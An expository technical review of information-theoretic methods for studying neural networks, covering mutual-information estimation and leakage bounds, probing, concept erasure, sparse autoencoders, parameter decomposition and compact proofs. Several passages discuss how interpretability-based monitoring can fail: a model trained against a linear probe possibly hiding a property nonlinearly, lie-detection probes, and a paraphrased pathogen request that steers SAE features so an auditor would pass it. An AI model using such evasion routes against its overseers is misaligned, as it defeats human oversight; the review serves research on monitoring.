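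Foresti and colleagues got much more accurate estimates by compressing the data first. Critic-based methods failed completely on raw colour photographs, but their errors were at most 0.03 nats after a trained network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers. This works only if the compressor keeps the information the two variables share.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) make that kind of assumption explicit in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They argue that neural estimates can be reliable when a few hidden variables carry all the dependence, and report good results with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples. Their procedure repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, extrapolates to correct the bias, and attaches a confidence interval or a warning. This improves on reporting a single number, but taking subsets can't reveal an event that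 is missing from the whole sample.

### Using language models as estimators

Text has too many possible values to estimate its probabilities by counting, but a language model can supply them. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) prompts a model for these probabilities to estimate pointwise mutual information, ln[p(y | x) / p(y)], which is the contribution of a single pair. In a word-association experiment, 94% of people answered "push" to "shove", while "push" made up 0.05% of all answers, which gives 7.5 nats. The best prompting methods reached a rank correlation of up to 0.78 with values from human data. On two of the three datasets, the main obstacle was the base rate p(y), which depends on the dataset and which the model had to guess. A correlation like this may be good enough for ranking pairs, but it doesn't give an upper or lower bound on mutual information.

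Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, estimated how much information the first half of a passage carries about the second, using the probabilities that Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters, assigns to text. They found that this information grows as a power of the passage's length across thousands of tokens. One of their two estimators is a difference of entropies. The other, vCLUB, subtracts the average log-probability of mismatched second halves from that of the true ones. It is an upper bound on the information if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones, which nobody can check directly for human writing. They also point out that an earlier study had found more information between two adjacent stretches of text than between the first stretch and a longer continuation that included the second, which is impossible because adding text cannot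 reduce the information.

### Why "nothing leaks" is harder to show

A lower bound is enough to show that a model's answers reveal a secret. A guaranteed minimum of 2.77 nats proves a leak, even if the method could not have returned a higher value. Showing that nothing leaks requires an upper bound. A critic's low score does not provide one, because the critic may have missed the pattern.

No method can fix this without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose X is a random 128-bit string, and a fixed, secret, randomly filled lookup table pairs each value of X with a different 128-bit string Y. Y then carries all 128 bits of information about X. But until some X repeats, which takes around 2^64 samples, the pairs look just like unrelated random strings. An upper bound that is valid for every distribution therefore has to allow for 128 bits even when the strings are unrelated.

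Mutual information is an average, so it can also be small when a leak is serious. A model that reveals a 128-bit key in one answer out of a million leaks only about 0.0001 bits per answer on average.

### When known structure makes the estimate sound

The size of the output gives an upper bound on mutual information without any sampling. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit about anything, and an answer of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 156 bits.

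When both variables have a modest number of possible values, samples can support a claim that leakage is below a threshold. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell zero information from at least ε. If the variables have a and c possible values, with a ≥ c, the number is of the order of

min{ a^(3/4) c^(1/4) / ε, a^(2/3) c^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) }

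up to logarithmic factors. For a secret with 1,000 possible values, a yes-or-no answer and a threshold of 0.01, this comes to about 21,000, before constants. If the true value lies between zero and the threshold, the test may give either result, so passing it supports "less than ε" and not "zero".

Researchers can also choose the distribution of the secret themselves. For example, they can plant a random 64-bit key X in each prompt and train a decoder to recover it from the model's output Y. H(X) is then exactly 64 bits, and the decoder's cross-entropy is at least H(X | Y), so 64 minus that cross-entropy is a valid lower bound on the mutual information (Song and Ermon describe the general form). If the decoder recovers all the keys in 1,000 new trials, the researchers can certify more than 63 bits with 99% confidence, provided they had reserved a little probability for mistakes. That is about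 44 nats, far above ln 1,000 (about 6.9), and the limit does not apply because the researchers know the distribution of X.

The model's output probabilities p(y | x) help in finding an upper bound. For any reference distribution r(y) chosen in advance, the true average of ln[p(y | x) / r(y)] equals the mutual information plus KL(p(y)‖r(y)), so it is never below the mutual information. When the rest of the prompt is fixed, a natural choice of r is the model's output distribution without the secret. If there are limits on how extreme the log-ratios can be, an ordinary confidence interval accounts for the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N. The probabilities are exact here because the outputs come from the model itself, whereas Chen and colleagues had to use a model as a stand-in for human writers. The bound holds only for the distribution of secrets and prompts that the researchers sampled.

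## What a probe shows about what a model knows

To find out whether a model represents a property, such as a word's grammatical role or a statement's truth, researchers often train a probe, a small predictor that takes the model's internal activations as input and outputs the property. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations must contain information about the property. The mutual information between the activations and the property measures how much they contain, but this quantity is unrelated to what the model has learned.

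### Why mutual information cannot show learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Let S be a sentence, T the part of speech of one of its words, and R the activations that BERT calculates from S. By the data processing inequality, I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, the two are equal, so BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does.

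The same argument applies to a network with random weights, as long as the network maps different sentences to different representations. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned grammar from one that has learned nothing.

If a probe predicts T with probabilities q, H(T) minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. To estimate mutual information, researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. Pimentel and colleagues did this in eleven languages. In English, the part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits, and fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, reduced it to 0.39. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23. BERT's activations can't hold less information than fastText's vectors, because they identify the word. The probes,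 trained on about 38,000 words, had failed to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, but left open how to do so.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a reader with limited computing power can use. In their example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, but such a reader can learn almost nothing from it.

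Their definition names the reader. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader can use, and let f[x](y) be the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y) = the same, for predictors that receive no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

I_V is the usable information, or V-information. Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input, so I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals the mutual information.

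In the earlier XOR example, Y is 1 when two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, differ. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It can do no better here than predict a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. Adding the product X₁X₂ as a third input lets logistic regression get arbitrarily close to the full bit, because Y = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂. The product adds no mutual information, but it raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1. Usable information therefore does not obey the data processing inequality, and a network's early layers can create it for the later ones.

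A probe with a hidden layer could have extracted the same bit from X₁ and X₂ alone. The usable information in a layer is therefore 0 or 1 bit depending on the choice of V, so a figure in bits means little unless the researcher states which predictors V contains.

Fixing V also makes estimation much easier. Xu and colleagues proved that, for simple families whose log-probabilities stay within a known range, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. This gives both an upper and a lower bound, which is impossible for mutual information without assumptions about the distribution. But the upper bound applies only to readers in V, so an encrypted message could pass a test based on it even though someone with the key could read all of it.

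### When the probe learns the task

A large probe with plenty of labelled examples might learn grammar on its own and use the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have no pattern, the probe has to memorize each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

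On ELMo, another language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The real scores are almost identical, but the larger probe can memorize nearly any tagging. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on random parts of speech to 80.6% and its score on real ones by only 0.1 points.

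Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, though much of knowing a language is memorizing what individual words do. That seems fair, and a random task is also useful only if it matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

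### Counting the bits it takes to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to learn from the activations. They use the prequential code to send the property's labels in blocks to a receiver who, like the sender, already has the activations. After each block, sender and receiver retrain the same probe on all the labels sent so far. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels, and each later block takes as many bits as the probe trained on the earlier blocks needs to encode it. The total is the description length. Voita and Titov end the first three blocks at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, and roughly double the endpoint each time.

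Suppose we have 800 yes-or-no labels, evenly split, and want to compare two layers. After training on all 800, the probes for both layers are 97% accurate on new examples and need 0.2 bits per label. They differ only in how many training labels they needed to reach that performance.

| Labels sent | Labels already seen | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
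| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits | 400 × 0.3 = 120 bits |
| Total | | 250 bits | 430 bits |

With the finished probe, encoding the 800 labels would take 160 bits for either layer. The other 90 bits for layer A and 270 for layer B are needed to learn the probe, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

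In Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo, code length was more reliable than accuracy for the layer of word vectors that the model computes before using any context. Their probe was 93.7% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which wrongly suggests that the layer represents the random tags better. The real tags needed a shorter code, 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, comparing accuracies on this layer gave the wrong result eight times, and comparing code lengths never did.

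Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information cannot do. On a second part-of-speech dataset, the probe on ELMo's first contextual layer was 97.8% accurate. When Voita and Titov replaced all the weights above the word vectors with random ones, a probe on the same layer was still 95.7% accurate, but the code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

The number still depends on the probe, how it is trained and the amount of data. If the example above had 80,000 labels and both probes stayed at 0.2 bits per label, the totals would be 16,090 and 16,270 bits. Layer B's code would still be 180 bits longer, but that is a difference of only about 1%. Comparisons between layers or models are therefore safest with the same probe and the same dataset.

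### Removing a property to see if the model needs it

A short code shows that a property is easy to extract, but the model may never use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's final activations and tested whether BERT could still predict words. They used INLP, which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats with a new probe until none does noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

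Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe on BERT could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property reduced word-prediction accuracy. They suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. The result also depends on the input, since deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points when they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training.

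INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to delete information about dependency labels, which describe how words relate grammatically. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions instead reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop probably had little to do with grammar.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a way to remove everything a linear predictor can use to predict a class, while changing the activations as little as possible. It proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. The result holds for cross-entropy and every other convex loss (one where the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction).

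Half of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average prediction over a class equals its prediction at that class's average activation. If all the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, replacing every prediction with this shared average cannot increase the loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

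An eraser therefore only has to make the class averages equal. LEACE first rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then removes the directions that correlate with the label and reverses the rescaling. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360. After erasure, the usable information about the label, as Xu and colleagues define it, is exactly zero for linear predictors, at least on the distribution used to fit the eraser.

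*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with the new eraser. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any deletion. Each random control removes as many directions as the method to its left.

| Deleted property | INLP (2020) | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
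|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.1% | 12.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3% | 56.5% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

BERT uses all three properties, but far less than the 2020 figures suggest. LEACE may underestimate this use, since BERT could still be using nonlinear traces of the properties that LEACE didn't remove.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. This raised the loss of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older eraser, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting from word frequencies alone. The models rely on parts of speech, but the measured reliance depends heavily on the eraser.

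### What survives erasure

The two-bit example shows that a guarantee against linear probes may give no protection against nonlinear ones. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are both 0.5 whether or not the bits differ, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. A probe with a hidden layer could still determine whether the bits differ. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) has a similar example with two points in each class.

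The guarantee doesn't cover every linear rule. Suppose every member of group A has an activation of 0, while three quarters of group B have 1 and the rest have −3. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the activation. But if the groups are equal in size, the rule "above 0.5 means B" is right 87.5% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to counting errors because that isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about scores that rank one group above another.

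That paper also contrasts LEACE's guarantee with a stricter one that holds separately for each value of the task label. For example, an activation might be higher for women than for men among nurses but lower among surgeons. The overall averages for women and men could match, but anyone who also knew the profession could still use the activation to guess gender better than chance.

Nonlinear erasers reduce the leakage, but nobody can test them against every possible probe. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after earlier nonlinear methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its own eraser with several types of probe. On one dataset, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, a four-layer network recovered the erased attribute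 with 52.9% accuracy, which on its own would suggest almost perfect erasure, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general solution exists, because a network could in principle encode a property cryptographically. Finding that property would then be intractable, let alone removing it cleanly.

### Decodable properties that do not drive behaviour

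Researchers can also test whether a model uses a property by changing its activations instead of erasing the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping in activations from another image had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. Probe results alone would have led researchers to think that the final-layer activations affected the answer and the middle-layer ones did not.

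*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar split in language models, for a grammatical property that probes could detect. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the models' behaviour at any strength the researchers tried. Replacing whole activations at particular layers did change it. The models were using something in those layers, but apparently not the direction the probe had found.

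Even when pushing the activations changes behaviour, the evidence can be weak, because a large push may put them in a state that never occurs naturally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined an internal feature that responds to names a model does not recognize. Turning it up strongly makes the model decline to answer, which suggests that the model uses this feature to decline when it doesn't know a name. But when Che and Li copied values of the feature from real prompts into matching ones, they reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference in how often the model declines. The feature tracks whether the model knows a name and can control its behaviour, but it seems to explain little of its normal behaviour.

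### Which questions a probe's bits can settle

A probe can show that a model has stored facts. Suppose researchers collect 10,000 statements about unrelated facts, half of them true, and train a probe on the model's activations for 50 of them. If the probe then gives well-calibrated probabilities and is 95% accurate on the other 9,950, it removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty per statement, or 7,100 bits in total. The training labels contain at most 50 bits, so the rest must come from the model's weights, unless the wording of the statements gives the answers away. Researchers can test for that by training the same probe on an untrained network. Mutual information does not measure this kind of knowledge because it assumes an observer who already knows which statements are true.

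The number of bits doesn't establish which property the probe has found. If every true statement in the sample is also widely believed, a probe for popular belief would do just as well. This is one reason that using probes to detect lies requires further evidence. Showing that the model uses this information when it answers requires an intervention, preferably one that keeps the activations within their natural range.

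A probe's failure is harder to interpret. It shows only that a particular kind of probe, trained on a particular amount of data, found little. The information may still be there in another form. This matters most if developers train a model against a probe. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under a constraint against encoding a property linearly would learn to encode it nonlinearly. If it did, a linear probe would measure zero bits while the model still used the property.

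## Description length as a measure of a good explanation

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they already have in mind. Mechanistic interpretability aims more broadly to work out the steps by which a network computes its output, so researchers need a way to choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations of the same network, both of which seemed valid.

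One rule is to prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful to the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue for it using the two-part code of MDL, with the network in place of the data:

L(explanation) + L(network | explanation)

L(network | explanation) is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. Ordinary data contain noise, so nobody knows how closely a hypothesis should fit them, but researchers have a network's exact weights and can measure every mismatch. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set the largest mismatch they will allow and look for the shortest explanation within that limit. The limit excludes explanations as vague as "it predicts text", and the preference for short explanations keeps a printout of the weights from being the best one.

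The rule rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail: everyone measures length in the same code, someone has checked how faithful the explanation is, and people find short explanations easier to understand.

### Sparse features and code length

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Developers usually train SAEs to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active features as possible, because fewer features seem easier to interpret. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose minimizing description length instead, and call the result an MDL-SAE.

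They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. The sender transmits the dictionary once. Each feature in it is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector. For every token, the sender then transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the friend multiplies each active feature by its strength and adds up the results. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

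L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where log₂ D is the cost of naming one feature. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, one SAE has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits per strength, that comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison flatters the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues admit, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

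A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features to reconstruct the activations of a model such as GPT-2 with the same accuracy, but identifying each active feature takes more bits.

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Active per token | 60 | 40 |
| Bits to name one feature | 10 | 20 |
| Message per token, 7-bit strengths | 60 × 17 = 1,020 bits | 40 × 27 = 1,080 bits |
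| Message per token, 16-bit strengths | 60 × 26 = 1,560 bits | 40 × 36 = 1,440 bits |
| Dictionary, sent once | 5.5 million bits | 5.6 billion bits |

The large dictionary is sparser, yet with 7-bit strengths its messages are longer. With 16-bit strengths they are shorter. The ranking depends on a choice of precision that has nothing to do with how GPT-2 works, so a description length means little until researchers agree on the code. (The bottom row assumes 7 bits for each number in the dictionary.)

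Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size and a lot of data, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data. As an extreme case, they consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token. Their formula actually gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405. But a lookup table needs entries only for activations that occur in the dataset. With a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits, so the formula would rank memorization far above the SAE. Including the dictionary in the description length prevents this, because each new entry adds 5,376 bits.

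Minimizing description length gave sensible results on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active features learned fragments of digits, and very large ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits, much like copies of the training images. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but they judged the features by eye, and people already think of digits as made of strokes.

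Description length can also limit feature splitting, in which a larger SAE breaks one feature into many. Some SAEs have dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose concepts A and B are each present half the time, independently. With one feature for each, an average of 1 feature is active and the code takes 2 bits. With separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both", the average falls to 0.75 active features, but the code grows to 2.43 bits (three features at 0.81 bits each). Training for description length would therefore avoid this split, which training for sparsity would favour. If A and B usually occur together, with "both" at 45% and each "only" case at 5%, the split shortens the code from 2 bits to 1.57.

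### When a short description is hard to read

A description can be short but unreadable, like a zip file of a document. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. A reader should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several active features should be their separate explanations combined. Otherwise the reader would have to learn how features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs, far too many for anyone to learn.

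Requiring a code that people can read one feature at a time makes the description longer. When A and B are independent, there are four equally likely cases, so a code that treats the three split features jointly needs only 2 bits, compared with 2.43 bits for coding them separately.

Gauderis and colleagues deal with the problem by splitting the length of an explanation into the bits that describe the parts of the network and how they connect, and the bits it takes to explain those parts to a person. A more compact decomposition gives a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of description as it adds in explaining the parts. They call this the parsimony criterion. For example, a decomposition that saves 1,000 bits of description but whose parts take 1,500 more bits to explain is worse than the original. The criterion seems right, but the number of bits it takes to explain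 the parts depends on what the reader already knows, and they don't offer a way to measure it.

They prove that compression always helps if the code assigns shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret, but it is unclear whether a given code does this. They are optimistic because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, since the regularities it exploits are often the concepts that people use for the same task. They also acknowledge that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human.

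Other measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of parts in an explanation, the number of bits it takes to state, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ordinary SAE training minimizes the number of parts, and MDL-SAEs minimize the number of bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure is right for interpretability. For now, description length is most useful for comparing explanations of the same kind, such as two SAEs for one layer, where the effort needed to interpret each one is likely to be similar.

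### Whether the stand-in matches the network

An SAE is a separate network that stands in for part of the original model, and researchers usually measure its accuracy only on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested the effect of rephrasing the input. In one example, the most active features for a request concerned cultivating a pathogen. For a paraphrase of the same request, they concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on the features would have let it through.

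For GPT-2's SAE, they compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. In the worst layer, the overlap was 0.27, meaning about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about 2 features. The other models they tested were mostly less sensitive, but none was stable.

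Some of this change may accurately reflect the model, because its next-word prediction also changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the SAE's error for all activations in a region around each sentence. Both this limit and the largest errors they could find rose in later layers. Training the SAE against worst-case inputs lowered the limit by about 90% in the layer they studied and reduced the number of active features by 81%, so a shorter description can also be more faithful. Even after this training, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase.

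### Decomposing the weights

SAEs describe a network's activations, but some researchers have tried to find a short description of the weights that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into a sum of components. Each component is a list of the same length, so it can include weights from several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered across many layers, a single component could in principle contain the whole mechanism.

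APD trains the components to meet three conditions, which Braun and colleagues derive from MDL. The components must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means that it spans few layers and its weight matrices have low rank. For each input, APD estimates which components affect the output most, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. But every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, so APD is hard to use on larger models.

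Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a successor from later in 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each input, and SPD checks the prediction by removing random amounts of the other pieces.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the removals that do the most damage, and it penalizes pieces that matter on many inputs. The method split the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, only 205 of these matter at any one position in a text.

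The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The pieces therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned. But many of them have recognizable roles, and the researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one piece by hand.

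### A lookup table that passes the simpler tests

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show that matching the network's output is not enough. Their decomposition has a component for every training input, which produces the right output on that input and is marked as unimportant on all others. One leftover component, never marked as important, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition adds up correctly, uses one component per input and reproduces every training output, but it is only a lookup table and contains no information about how the network computes anything.

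A network with a single weight shows how to catch the problem. Suppose it multiplies its input by 3, and there are two training inputs. The lookup table has a component of 3 for each input and a leftover component of −3, which add up to 3. If we keep only the first input's component, the weight is 3 and the output is correct. But if we remove only the leftover component, the weight becomes 6 and the output is wrong.

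VPD therefore requires that removing the unimportant pieces, in any combination, wholly or partly, leave the output unchanged. This rule excludes the lookup table. It also lets researchers combine explanations, because the pieces that matter for one input can stay in place without changing the output for another. Two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing only one would change the output.

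The 67-million-parameter model meets this requirement only partly. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so removing the combination found after 320 steps made the model much worse than random guessing.

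Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit tiny interference between circuits that play no real part in the answer. They suggest asking whether a decomposition withstands the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. This standard is sensible for editing a known behaviour but less reassuring when looking for a rare and dangerous one, since researchers can't know in advance which combinations of removals matter.

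Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy" for a short description of the computation. Rank, for example, can undercount mechanisms. In one theoretical network, eight separate circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix, so a penalty on rank does not favor separating them. VPD's penalty on frequently used pieces addresses this case, but the researchers say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

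### Compact proofs

One way to test an explanation of a neural network is to see how much it shortens a proof about that network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tried this on small one-layer transformers that read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each proof combines a program that calculates a score from the network's weights with a theorem that the score never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

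| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use a detailed account of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

These are averages over 151 networks. The detailed account is that the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to. Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers requires less insight. It works because the network's paths combine so that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the more varied ones.

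The proof allows for the worst possible behavior of anything the explanation leaves out. An unfaithful explanation therefore gives a weak guarantee, even if it looks accurate on a few well-chosen test inputs. Among proofs that used the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that the simplification fitted better.

This strictness is also the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models. A simplified account leaves many small errors with no known pattern, and a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

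*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to the task the two teams had disagreed about. It converts the rival explanations into proofs and finds that a new explanation gives tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy. The paper concludes that the earlier explanations did not fully account for the networks' behaviour, so proof length helped to settle the dispute.

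Gross and colleagues had to write their proof strategies by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, an SAE that describes several layers with one set of features. For whole models, the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee. But one of the error terms measures how much features interact within a neuron, and the researchers used it as a penalty when training a crosscoder on a model with 33 million parameters. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the tested layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

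### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that proving a lack of structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. New evidence can overturn such an explanation. On the network that finds the largest of several numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

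To score these explanations, ARC adds up two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output then has 0.415 bits of surprise, and the total, including the bit for the explanation, falls to 107.25 bits.

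The pattern of NOT gates in one half of the circuit mirrors the pattern in the other half. Including this adds another 15 bits to the explanation and raises the expected chance of TRUE to 78.1%, for a total of 107.17 bits, which is hardly an improvement. But with 7 more bits, the explanation can also include that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. Together these patterns make one half the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains in the outputs, and the total is the 23 bits of the explanation.

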